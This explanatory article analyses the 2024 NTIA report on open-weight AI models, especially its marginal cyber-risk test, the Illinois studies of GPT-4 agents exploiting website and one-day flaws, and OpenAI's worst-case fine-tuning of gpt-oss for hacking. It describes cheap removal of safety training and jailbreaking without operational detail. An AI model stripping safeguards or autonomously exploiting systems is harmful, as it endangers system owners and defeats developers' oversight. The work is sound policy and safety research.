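# Cyber risk in the 2024 NTIA report on open-weight AI models, and what its reasoning means for the theft of closed weights

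## What is the NTIA report, and what was it asked to decide?

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is a report to the US President about large AI models that anyone can download, run and alter. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, published it on July 30, 2024. The report concluded that the government should monitor these models but not restrict them "at this time". One of the dangers it considered was that hackers might use these models to find flaws in other people's software or write code to exploit them.

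NTIA concluded that the evidence was too thin to justify restricting the models, and also too thin to rule out restrictions permanently. It did not conclude that the models were safe. The publicity makes it easy to miss that NTIA left restrictions open. The press release from the same day (NTIA, 2024) is headlined "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", although its text calls for monitoring and mentions possible future restrictions.

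NTIA advises the President on telecommunications and information policy, and most of its programs concern broadband, radio spectrum and public-safety communications. It took up AI models because President Biden told it to in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives federal agencies a long set of instructions about AI. Section 4.6 concerns models whose weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's output, are "widely available". It states that publishing weights can greatly benefit innovation but can also create substantial security risks, and the only such risk it names is that people will remove a model's safeguards.

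Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with policy recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks of these models, their benefits for research and innovation, and the voluntary, regulatory and international means of managing them. NTIA therefore had no legal decision to make, and Biden did not ask it a yes-or-no question about a ban. NTIA itself reduced the matter to a choice among three policies: restrict the weights, monitor the models and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness.

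Section 4.6 of the order was about weights that were already public. The theft of weights that a developer means to keep secret came up in section 4.2, under which Commerce was to require companies developing the most powerful models to report how they protected their weights, physically and against hackers.

### The consultation

NTIA started the consultation on December 13, 2023, with an event at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington civil-society group. The transcript, CDT's *Launch of NTIA's Public Consultation Process* (2024), gives a fair idea of how much people disagreed. Alan Davidson, then head of NTIA, said he had heard a venture capitalist object that "you don't open source the Manhattan project". He also raised the opposing worry that a few companies would control the most important models, and that closed systems can themselves undermine security. Elizabeth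 Seger, who studied the release of AI models at the research group GovAI, granted that the models of the day added little danger beyond that of a Google search. She was more concerned about later models, and urged policymakers to monitor the most advanced ones and take care over releases as capabilities grew. NTIA recommended much the same approach seven months later.

The formal request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, with a deadline of March 27, and contained nine groups of questions. NTIA asked how states and other actors might use open weights to create security risks, and how those risks compared with those from closed models and ordinary software. It asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It also asked what kinds of secure storage might prevent "unintentional distribution of model weights", which could include leaks and theft.

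On March 21, while comments were still coming in, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held an event on the same subject with NTIA and the State Department. Davidson (2024), in *National Security and Open Weight Models*, called the President's request a "homework assignment" and invited views on how foreign adversaries might use open models. NTIA later counted 332 written comments and two public events. The report does not name the events, but they were probably the ones at CDT and CSIS. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also held her own meeting, and according to the Department of Commerce the guests included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the research organization RAND.

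The 270-day deadline fell on July 26, 2024, and NTIA published the report four days later. NTIA wrote that it had based its findings largely on the comments and events, along with existing research, and it reported no tests of its own. The report therefore relies on other people's evidence as it stood in the first half of 2024. Many of the commenters had a commercial interest in the answer. Meta and Stability AI published weights, while OpenAI sold access to models whose weights it did not release. These interests don't make the comments wrong, but they affect how far the findings can be relied on.

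### Model weights, and what follows when a developer publishes them

An AI model's weights are the numbers that determine how it calculates an output from an input, such as a typed question. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights little by little, using an enormous number of examples, until the outputs suit the developer's purpose. Training accounts for most of the cost of a large model. As NTIA (2024) explained when it announced the request for comment, a person who has the weights does not need to repeat the training. They still need a computer big enough to run the model.

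Developers who keep a model's weights private still let people use it through a website or an API (an interface that lets programs send requests to a model running on the developer's machines). Users receive only the model's answers, and the developer can screen their requests, keep records of them and close accounts. With an open-weight model, users download the weights, so the developer can't screen or record their requests or cut off their access.

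Some arrangements fall between fully open and fully closed. A developer can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages and check for problems before each one. It can also publish a base model and keep a customized version closed. Several speakers in the consultation therefore preferred to describe openness as a "gradient". A report on risk still has good reason to concentrate on the weights. Two panelists at CDT, Seger and the Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the main misuse risks arise from the weights alone, whereas many of the benefits of openness, such as checking a model for bias, also require the training data and code.

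NTIA's *Background* chapter lists three consequences of publishing weights.

First, users can change the model. They usually do this by training it further on new data (fine-tuning), such as text in a language it handles badly. They can also store the weights at lower precision (quantization), delete some of them (pruning) or merge several models into one, none of which requires new data. All of these methods take far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch.

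It is just as cheap for people with bad intentions. A model that declines to write malware usually does so because its developer trained it to, and more training can undo that. Other safeguards are filters around the model, which someone running a private copy can leave out. NTIA cited an experiment by Gade and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Users also "jailbreak" closed models with cleverly worded prompts, and some developers allow fine-tuning through an API, which can weaken safeguards too. But the developer of a closed model can still inspect what users send and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and NTIA found that such countermeasures do not work reliably once the weights are available. Safeguards can be defeated in both kinds of model, but apparently much more easily in open ones.

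The second consequence is that the developer cannot take the model back or see what people do with it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on. NTIA's example was Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users copy pieces of a file from one another, so no central party can stop the sharing.

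Third, the model runs on computers that the user owns or rents. A hospital or a bank may want this because it can use the model without showing confidential data to an AI company, but an attacker gets the same privacy. However, NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, so legal tools such as takedown requests may be more effective against them than against a small model on a personal computer.

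### Which models the order covered

Biden's order did not ask about every downloadable model. It asked about "dual-use foundation models", and section 3(k) of the Federal Register text defines these by several conditions that a model must meet together:

- its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns from the data itself, for example by predicting the next word, without people labeling each example);
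- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights;
- it applies across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

One example of such a task is making it substantially easier for non-experts to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another is "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" against many kinds of target. The third is helping an AI system evade human control by deception or obfuscation.

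The words about easy modification matter a lot, and so does the sentence after the examples, under which a model still meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards against the dangerous uses. For open weights, this is the only reading that makes sense. If $200 of fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal, a policymaker can infer very little from that refusal about what the model can do in other hands.

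The size condition is a weaker part of the definition. "At least tens of billions" is vague, and NTIA took it to mean 10 billion parameters, which put many capable open models outside the report. NTIA acknowledged the problem and gave Llama 3 8B as an example. That model did not exist when Biden signed the order, and its roughly 8 billion parameters put it below the threshold. Yet it beats Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model nearly nine times its size, on a number of benchmarks. If developers keep getting more out of smaller models, a size threshold will exclude more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

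Taken strictly, the last condition might have excluded nearly every open model of 2024, a problem NTIA did not discuss at any length. NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and it found the added cyber risk unclear. Yet it called Mixtral 8x7B a dual-use foundation model without pointing to any test of dangerous ability. In practice, NTIA seems to have sorted models by size and then investigated whether they were dangerous. That was probably the only workable approach, since NTIA would have had almost nothing to examine if it had confined the report to models of proven danger.

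### Where cyber risk comes into the report

The report discusses cyber risk mainly in its chapter on public safety, which considers two risks, weapons of mass destruction and offensive cyber operations. The cyber part is little more than a page long and covers phishing and other deception, automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws, malware, and attacks on other AI models. NTIA counted only the risk that open weights add beyond closed models, other technology and open models already released, and it called this added cyber risk uncertain. The same chapter lists cyber defense among the benefits of open weights.

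The chapter on geopolitics discusses cyber operations again. OpenAI had told NTIA that it disrupted hackers with links to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, and that keeping the model behind an API had helped. In the summary of risks and benefits, NTIA lists as an open question whether open weights help attackers more than they help research on defense.

The policy chapter's references to cyber risk are scattered. NTIA noted that monitoring this risk might require several agencies to pool their expertise. It warned that if the government only promoted openness, a model that created new cyber threats could reach everyone "from foreign nations to amateur technologists", and it recommended more research on the subject. But its example of a dangerous model, in the case for restricting weights, was one trained on biological data. The template at the end of the report, which shows how officials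 might turn evidence into action, concerns someone who needs physical materials to make a weapon. NTIA never worked through a cyber case in the same way, although an attacker who needs only a computer and a connection poses a rather different problem from one who has to buy chemicals.

The report was advice to the President and had no legal effect. It did not require developers or federal agencies to do anything differently. NTIA mentioned export-control law and new legislation as possible routes to restrictions if the evidence ever called for them, but said it had not examined legal authority in detail. The order behind the report lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

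## What counts as a marginal risk in the report?

NTIA considered only the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning what public weights add to the dangers people already face, rather than their total risk. If a search engine, a free hacking tool or a chatbot behind an API would help an attacker just as much, that help does not count as a marginal risk of open weights, however much damage the attacker does with it.

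This choice followed from Biden's assignment, because NTIA was looking for risks that a policy aimed specifically at open-weight models could change. NTIA's finding that the marginal cyber risk was uncertain therefore doesn't imply that the total cyber risk from AI is small.

### The three conditions

On pages 10 and 11, NTIA set out three conditions that a marginal risk meets:

1. The risk is greater with public weights than with closed ones. A risk that arises equally from both does not count.
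2. The risk is greater from dual-use foundation models than from other technology, such as search engines, and greater than from AI models that fall outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters.
3. The risk comes from models whose weights developers will publish in the future, over and above the risk from weights that are already public.

A few paragraphs after its one-sentence definition, NTIA wrote of risks that satisfy "all three conditions". This test is much more demanding than the definition, which mentions only closed models "or" other technologies and could suggest that a single comparison is enough. Under the stricter test, a model could make hacking far easier than it was in 2020 and still add no marginal risk if a closed model or an older open one makes it just as easy.

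The third condition exists because a restriction can only work on models that have not been released, so the relevant risk is the harm those models would add. NTIA noted that some policies do not restrict weights, and that the condition matters most for those that do. If officials were deciding whether to pay hospitals to patch their software faster, for example, the harm from models already in circulation would also be relevant.

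The same conditions apply to benefits. The privacy a hospital gains by running a model on its own computers meets the first condition, because closed models usually can't offer it. But if last year's open model already does what the hospital needs, the benefit of a new one may not meet the third condition.

NTIA acknowledged that risks meeting all three conditions "are difficult to assess based on current evidence". Researchers mostly study models that are already released, so their results help establish the baseline for measuring added risk but reveal little about what the next model will add. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might therefore arrive only after its release.

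### Where the test came from

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) had proposed much the same test. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technologies, but does not include NTIA's third condition, a comparison with earlier open models. The paper is dated February 27, 2024, one day after NTIA's request for comment appeared, and Kapoor had already spoken at the CDT event in December. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, GitHub, Hugging Face and other organizations that publish or host open models.

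The method comes from threat modeling in computer security and has six steps. It can be applied, for example, to phishing, in which an attacker uses a deceptive email to steal a password.

An analyst first identifies the threat by specifying who sends the phishing emails, how, and with what resources. Second, the analyst establishes how much phishing there would be without open models, and third, lists the existing defenses, such as spam filters. Fourth, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make phishing worse. A convincing AI-written email may add little risk if the filter catches it anyway. Fifth, the analyst considers how easily defenders could respond to any new risk, perhaps with AI of their own. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

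The order matters because people often start with a demonstration that a model can produce something dangerous, and stop there. Kapoor and colleagues' example was a model that gives accurate information about pandemic pathogens. The same information is on the internet, so the demonstration alone is not evidence of added risk. They applied their six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The cyber risk study, by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, lacked three steps, including evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed. In their own preliminary analysis of automated vulnerability detection, they judged the marginal risk low.

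NTIA adopted the comparison but not the procedure. It did not apply the six steps to phishing, malware or any other cyber threat, although doing so would have shown more clearly which evidence was missing.

Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged limits to their framework. It provides no way to weigh marginal risks against marginal benefits, and it leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, so they did not consider it a complete method for deciding whether to release one. It cannot account for risks that nobody has thought of yet. It can show that developers and online platforms need to coordinate, but it cannot make them do so.

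NTIA did not solve the first of these problems. It advised the government to consider intervening when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, but it offered no common scale for the two. It did not say, for example, how many prevented breaches would justify the loss of a useful research tool. Two officials who accept the test and agree on all the facts could therefore still reach opposite decisions.

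### Who asked for it

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with a marginal approach, and endnote 30 quotes 17 of those commenters. Meta asked for a comparison with both closed models and existing technologies. Microsoft, Mozilla, Databricks and GitHub also wanted the analysis to focus on marginal risk or to use similar baselines. CDT wanted the comparison to include smaller models, since they might carry similar risks and be even harder to control.

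Companies that publish or host open models had an obvious reason to like a test that leaves out whatever an attacker could get elsewhere. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats, and the consumer group Public Knowledge also told NTIA to consider marginal risk. Support therefore extended beyond the industry, though seventeen quotations out of 332 comments can't show what most commenters thought.

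Some commenters went beyond the test and took a position on who should bear the burden of proof, which its three conditions do not settle. GitHub argued that the available evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. BSA, a software trade association, wanted officials to consider specific policies only as they came to understand the marginal risk better. One could equally use the same test and require a developer to show that a release adds little risk. Because the evidence was thin in 2024, whichever side had the burden of proof was likely to lose.

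### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker tries to break into 100 targets. The attacker would breach 5 of them with ordinary hacking tools, 20 with a closed model whose developer monitors its use, 25 with the best open model already released, and 30 with a new open model.

| What the attacker would otherwise use | Breaches without the new model | Breaches with it | Margin |
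|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 5 | 30 | 25 |
| Monitored closed model | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Best existing open model | 25 | 30 | 5 |

The new model passes all three conditions, since every margin is above zero. But is its marginal risk 25, 10 or 5?

For an official deciding whether to block the release, the relevant margin is 5 breaches. If the release is blocked, the attacker will use the best alternative, the existing open model, and breach 25 targets instead of 30. In general, the effect of blocking a release is the number of breaches with the new model minus the number with the best remaining tool. The margin of 25 measures how much worse off the targets are than in a world with only ordinary tools, so it would be the natural figure for planning defense spending. The margin of 10 would apply to the release decision if no comparable open model existed.

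The result depends heavily on the figure for the closed model. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, so if the attacker does worse with the closed model in this example, it is because the developer refuses requests and closes accounts. Suppose the attacker learns to get around those measures and breaches 28 targets with the closed model. The new open model then adds only 2, even though the open model itself hasn't changed. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safe for much the same reason.

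NTIA also thought the marginal cyber risk probably varied with the type of attack and the attacker's existing skills. In this example, an expert team that can already breach 30 targets gains nothing, while a beginner might go from 0 to 10, so an average over both would hide the difference. The table also assumes a fixed number of attackers. If the new model is so cheap and easy to use that twice as many people try, the harm can double even if each attacker achieves the same as before.

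Researchers should also report the margin as a number of breaches, not only as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this with deaths: a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks. Similarly, an increase from 25 breaches to 30 and an increase from 5 to 6 are both 20%, but the first means five more victims and the second means one.

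### The 10-billion-parameter cutoff

The second condition reuses the executive order's size threshold. That threshold excludes Llama 3 8B, although the model outperforms Llama 2 70B on a number of benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't test hacking, so the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller model is better at it. But NTIA thought that the number of parameters needed for advanced capabilities might keep falling, perhaps at an increasing rate.

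The cutoff lets capable small models escape scrutiny. Because NTIA also used small models as a baseline, the condition, read literally, also lets a dangerous small model make a dangerous large one look better. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an open model with 8 billion parameters lets the attacker breach 28 of the 100 targets. Its own risk isn't counted because it is outside the report's scope, but it still reduces the margin of the new, larger model from 5 to 2.

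NTIA did not always keep to its size cutoff. It wrote that sufficiently capable AI tools for designing biological molecules belonged in the discussion whatever their size, since some have only a few hundred million parameters. It also noted that people make sexual abuse images with models far below the cutoff, and that a personal computer is enough to make a deepfake video. It made no similar exception in discussing cyber operations.

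For future monitoring, NTIA also suggested looking at other features, including the computing power and data used in training, the range of tasks a model can do, the specific harms it could cause and the number of people with access to it. The list is sensible, but most of these features are indirect signs of danger. For cyber risk, it would be simpler to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws, and to use its size only to decide which models to test first.

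### When the baseline keeps rising

The most common criticism of marginal-risk reasoning is that it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose the government decides to act only if a new open model lets an attacker breach at least 10 more targets out of 100 than the best existing open model does. That model allows 25. Five new models are then released one after another, and each adds 5. The attacker can now breach 50 targets, twice as many as at the start, but no release reached the threshold because each was compared only with the one before it.

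If officials had kept comparing with the original 25, the second release would have reached the threshold and the third would have exceeded it.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues raised this problem in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of research on general-purpose AI. They found a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to evaluate openness, and agreed that it helps keep interventions in proportion. But they argued that a company or regulator must first fix a stable level of tolerable risk. Otherwise, a series of small increases could lead to the release of an unacceptably dangerous model, which they called a "boiling frog" scenario. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* repeats the warning and adds that a system's effect on risk after release is hard to estimate because it depends so much on context.

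People can also mean different things by a baseline. Alaga and Chen, in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), distinguish a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that AI developers were inconsistent about which they used. In the example above, a developer could truthfully report a margin of 25 or of 5, depending on the baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the same inconsistency and warns that total risk could grow undetected as baselines shift.

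A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, criticizes marginal risk more bluntly. It points out that a developer can stay under any limit on the risk added by a single release by spreading the increase over several releases. One release that added 15 breaches would fail the threshold of 10, but three that each added 5 would pass. Risk also builds up across developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. The author accepted a reader's reply that risks from several developers overlap and so do not simply add up, but this does not affect the point about splitting up the increase.

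However, measuring each model's marginal risk separately can miss harm when models overlap. If two open models are equally useful to an attacker, removing only one would prevent no breaches, because the attacker could use the other. Each therefore has a marginal risk of zero, even if removing both would prevent 20 breaches. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives a legal analogy. A worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold all of them liable.

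### How AI companies have used the test

The rising baseline is also a practical problem. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's policy, for example, allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the rival.

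According to Williams and colleagues, the total risk from deliberate misuse would stay the same only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily, and gained nothing from using both models together. They considered the first two assumptions questionable and the third unlikely. The same doubts apply to NTIA's third condition. For example, two open models might each allow 25 breaches, but of partly different targets, so an attacker with both could breach 35. Comparing the models' separate totals would miss the 10 breaches that the second model adds.

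They also noted that this reasoning would sound odd in other industries. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. European transport regulation does require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, but its baseline is the best existing practice. The least careful company can end up setting the standard when the baseline is competitors' models.

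OpenAI's release of its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 shows how hard it is for outsiders to check judgments of marginal risk. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI released the models after concluding that they posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models, open or closed. Transformer called this standard a moving target, and OpenAI applied it without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. OpenAI's conclusion may well have been right, but its models then became part of the baseline for other developers' releases.

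### What the test can and cannot decide

The best argument for the test is that a restriction that prevents no harm has drawbacks and no benefit, and none of these objections refutes it. If the new model in the example allowed only 25 breaches, the same as the existing one, blocking it would protect nobody. The attacker would keep using the old model, and researchers and businesses would lose whatever the new one did better. NTIA wanted to avoid rules for open models that were "unduly stricter" than those for other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. This is a reasonable aim, and a policymaker who ignores it may ban things just because they sound dangerous.

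Marginal risk also suits hacking better than some other dangers, because hacking existed long before AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends it for risks of this kind, but warns that the right baseline is often unclear. If companies include their rivals' expected behavior in the baseline, each might act recklessly because it thinks the others will. Williams and colleagues noted that a difference in risk is generally easier to measure than total risk, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is poor.

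The argument about useless restrictions shows that blocking one particular release may be pointless, but not that the remaining 25 breaches are acceptable. NTIA itself cautioned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. It wanted the government to manage the risks of both open and closed models, though not necessarily by the same means.

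The argument also works less well for a series of releases than for a single one. Blocking any one of the five models in the earlier example might prevent only 5 breaches, but a rule that stopped all five would prevent 25. NTIA's third condition refers to restricting "a specific future set" of models, so officials could assess the five together and compare them with what was public beforehand. NTIA did not discuss how to choose such a set, even though the marginal risk officials find depends on that choice.

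One remedy is to measure risk against two baselines. Comparing the next model with the best existing alternative shows what restricting it would achieve. Comparing total risk with its level at a fixed date, such as 2023, shows how far it has risen and whether the government needs to take other measures, such as strengthening defenses. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that better defenses can lower the total even while models improve.

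Some open-weight developers now combine the marginal-risk test with fixed limits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organization Concordia AI, weighs openness against its marginal risks but also adopts "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, including in cyber offense. It recommends more conservative warning levels in pre-release tests for open models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add controls later.

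More than two years after the NTIA report, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones. NTIA recommended that the government set thresholds for each risk it monitored, but it gave no figure for cyber risk and did not say whether the baseline should stay fixed or move with each release.

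## How much did open models help attackers find and exploit software flaws?

According to NTIA's *Public Safety* chapter, the marginal cyber risk of open-weight models "remains unclear". NTIA did not estimate its size but leaned toward a modest effect. Attack tools had been getting easier for poorly resourced attackers to obtain for years, so NTIA thought that foundation models might be only "a continuation of existing trends" rather than a drastic change to cybersecurity. One of the tools it cited was Metasploit, a free framework that security testers and criminals use to run known attacks against a system.

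Open models are cheap to alter, and NTIA was concerned that fine-tuning one on cyber tasks might help attackers, especially those who run operations often enough to have good training data and somewhere to practice. In an endnote, it quoted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which expected the discovery and exploitation of flaws to depend on human expertise in the near term. AI would then mainly help people who were already capable, though the Centre thought that shortages of skill, time and money might matter less as better models spread.

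These were forecasts. For measurements of what models could do to software, NTIA cited two studies by a group at the University of Illinois.

### The two Illinois studies

In the earlier study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (February 2024) set up websites with 15 flaws in a sandbox, where an attack could not hurt anyone. They connected language models to a web browser, a command line and a Python interpreter, and gave them six public documents about web hacking. A model that can act through tools and respond to the results is called an agent. They asked each agent to hack the site without telling it which flaw to look for. The agent had five ten-minute tries, and one success was enough, since an attacker needs to get in only once.

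OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, exploited one, and eight open-weight models exploited none. Without the documents and the detailed instructions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73% to 13%. The researchers also tried GPT-4 on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained. It found a flaw in one of them, which held no personal information.

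The second study, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), used real software. It tested an agent on 15 one-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that are publicly known but that a system's owner has not yet patched. Fourteen came from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database and one from an academic paper. They included flaws in website software, Python packages and a program for managing containers, and more than half had a severity rating of high or critical in the database. The agent took only 91 lines of code to build. This time the agent received the published description of each flaw and had to work out how to exploit it.

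GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 within five tries, and 40% of its individual tries succeeded. The researchers put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with roughly $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. They also ran two free security tools, Metasploit and the web scanner ZAP.

| System | Website flaws exploited, of 15 | One-day flaws exploited, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 | 13 |
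| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Each of eight open-weight models | 0 | 0 |
| ZAP and Metasploit | not tested | 0 |

When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions of the flaws, the number GPT-4 could exploit fell from 13 to 1. It identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of those. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws described to it than at finding them.

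The open models' scores of zero are only limited evidence that open models could not exploit flaws of this kind. The test used only 15 flaws, so a model that could exploit one in ten such flaws would still have about a one-in-five chance of exploiting none. Half of the eight models had around 7 billion parameters, below NTIA's cutoff of 10 billion. Neither study included Llama 3, which NTIA discussed in its report. The researchers also did not fine-tune any of the models on cyber tasks, yet NTIA cited the one-day study to support its point about such fine-tuning.

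In the website study, Fang and colleagues found that most of the open models failed because they could not use the tools correctly or make a sensible plan. The best of them, OpenChat 3.5, tried the right kind of attack about a quarter of the time but could not adapt when the website responded. These weaknesses also limit agents at ordinary tasks such as booking flights, so developers were already working on them for commercial reasons. The researchers expected open models to become capable of hacking websites with further tuning.

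### Metasploit as a baseline

NTIA argued that attackers already have free tools such as Metasploit, so a model that helps them may not add much. This argument holds only if the free tools do roughly as well as the model. They did not in the study of one-day flaws, where Metasploit exploited none and GPT-4 exploited 13. NTIA cited the study but did not mention this result.

But the zero for Metasploit is not a fair measure either. Fang and colleagues could not run the two scanners on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and they acknowledged that neither tool can exploit a flaw on its own. Metasploit needs a person to choose the target and the attack, so a test without one shows little about what the tool can do in normal use.

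To learn how much a model adds, researchers would have to give one group of people Metasploit and another group the model, and compare the results. Neither NTIA nor the Illinois group did this. But the comparison in the one-day study is about right for attackers who want software that works through thousands of targets without supervision, because a tool that needs an operator for each target is a poor substitute.

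Metasploit was a poor baseline for judging how much models help attackers. Its availability did not justify NTIA's suggestion that models would change little, and its score of zero doesn't prove that GPT-4 added 13 exploits to what attackers could do.

The same two studies could support two compatible views of open models. One is that open models gave attackers no extra help in early 2024, since the eight tested had failed every test. The other is that such help would come at some later date, because GPT-4 showed that the ability existed and open models had so far tended to catch up with closed ones. NTIA could hold both views, and "unclear" was a reasonable word for a risk that was close to zero in the available tests and likely to grow.

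If a developer had released an open model as good as GPT-4 at these tasks, it would have exploited 13 one-day flaws, while older open models and the scanners exploited none. It would therefore easily have met NTIA's second and third conditions for a marginal risk. The first condition, that public weights add risk beyond closed models, is harder to judge. Fang and colleagues reported that OpenAI's API did not block their hacking agents at the time, so an attacker could have done much the same with GPT-4 itself. On a strict reading, the open model would then have added almost no risk. But OpenAI could have started blocking such requests later, which no one could have done with the open model.

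### Kapoor's analysis of vulnerability detection

Kapoor and colleagues were more definite than NTIA, but their judgment of low marginal risk covered only one threat, the automated discovery of software flaws. They didn't assess malware, which they thought needed a separate analysis.

They began with the situation before open models. Attackers have an inherent advantage, because they need only one flaw that works while defenders have to deal with all of them. Well-resourced attackers had also been automating the search for years with Metasploit and "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge amounts of odd input to see whether it breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first and fix what they found, pay outsiders to report flaws, and protect a system in layers so that one flaw was not enough to get through.

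Kapoor and colleagues then looked for signs that open models had increased the risk, but they knew of no case in which a malicious user had successfully automated the discovery of flaws with one. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. The researchers thought a closed model would not necessarily have been much safer, because security staff also search for flaws, and a developer cannot easily tell whether a request comes from them or from an attacker.

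They expected defenders to benefit as well. Researchers had already used language models to extend a popular fuzzing tool, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders have better access to their own systems than an intruder does, so they should gain more from rapid automated analysis.

The judgment of low risk depended on three assumptions that Kapoor and colleagues stated: defenders would continue to have better access to the most advanced tools for finding flaws, they would invest in using those tools, and the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

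The lack of known misuse in 2024 was weak evidence that existing defenses would cope with an open model that could break into systems on its own. The open models in the Illinois tests could barely operate a browser, so criminals could hardly have been using them that way. The conclusion therefore depended on its assumptions, which nobody could test until a more capable open model existed.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

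In August 2025, OpenAI published a much more thorough test of an open model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Before the release of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two open-weight models, the researchers tried to turn it into the most dangerous version an attacker could make, as well as measuring the version the public would download. This directly tested NTIA's idea about fine-tuning.

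The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever leads to success. For hacking, they used 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, puzzles that require breaking into a program or decoding a file to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a command line with security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that gave away the answers.

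They then tested it on professional-level challenges it had not seen in training. They also tested it on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where it had to carry out an attack from start to finish. They expected a security professional could solve most of the challenges and all five networks.

The training made little difference. The model improved on the professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and every version scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model from earlier that year. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the models, reports a final gap of only 3 percentage points. On the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The paper reports that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports that none did.

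Wallace and colleagues explained that removing the model's safety training gained nothing because the original never refused the cyber tasks. Web access hardly helped, partly because 74% of the time the model didn't try to use it. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools or gave up too early on a promising approach. The Illinois group had seen similar problems in much weaker models the year before.

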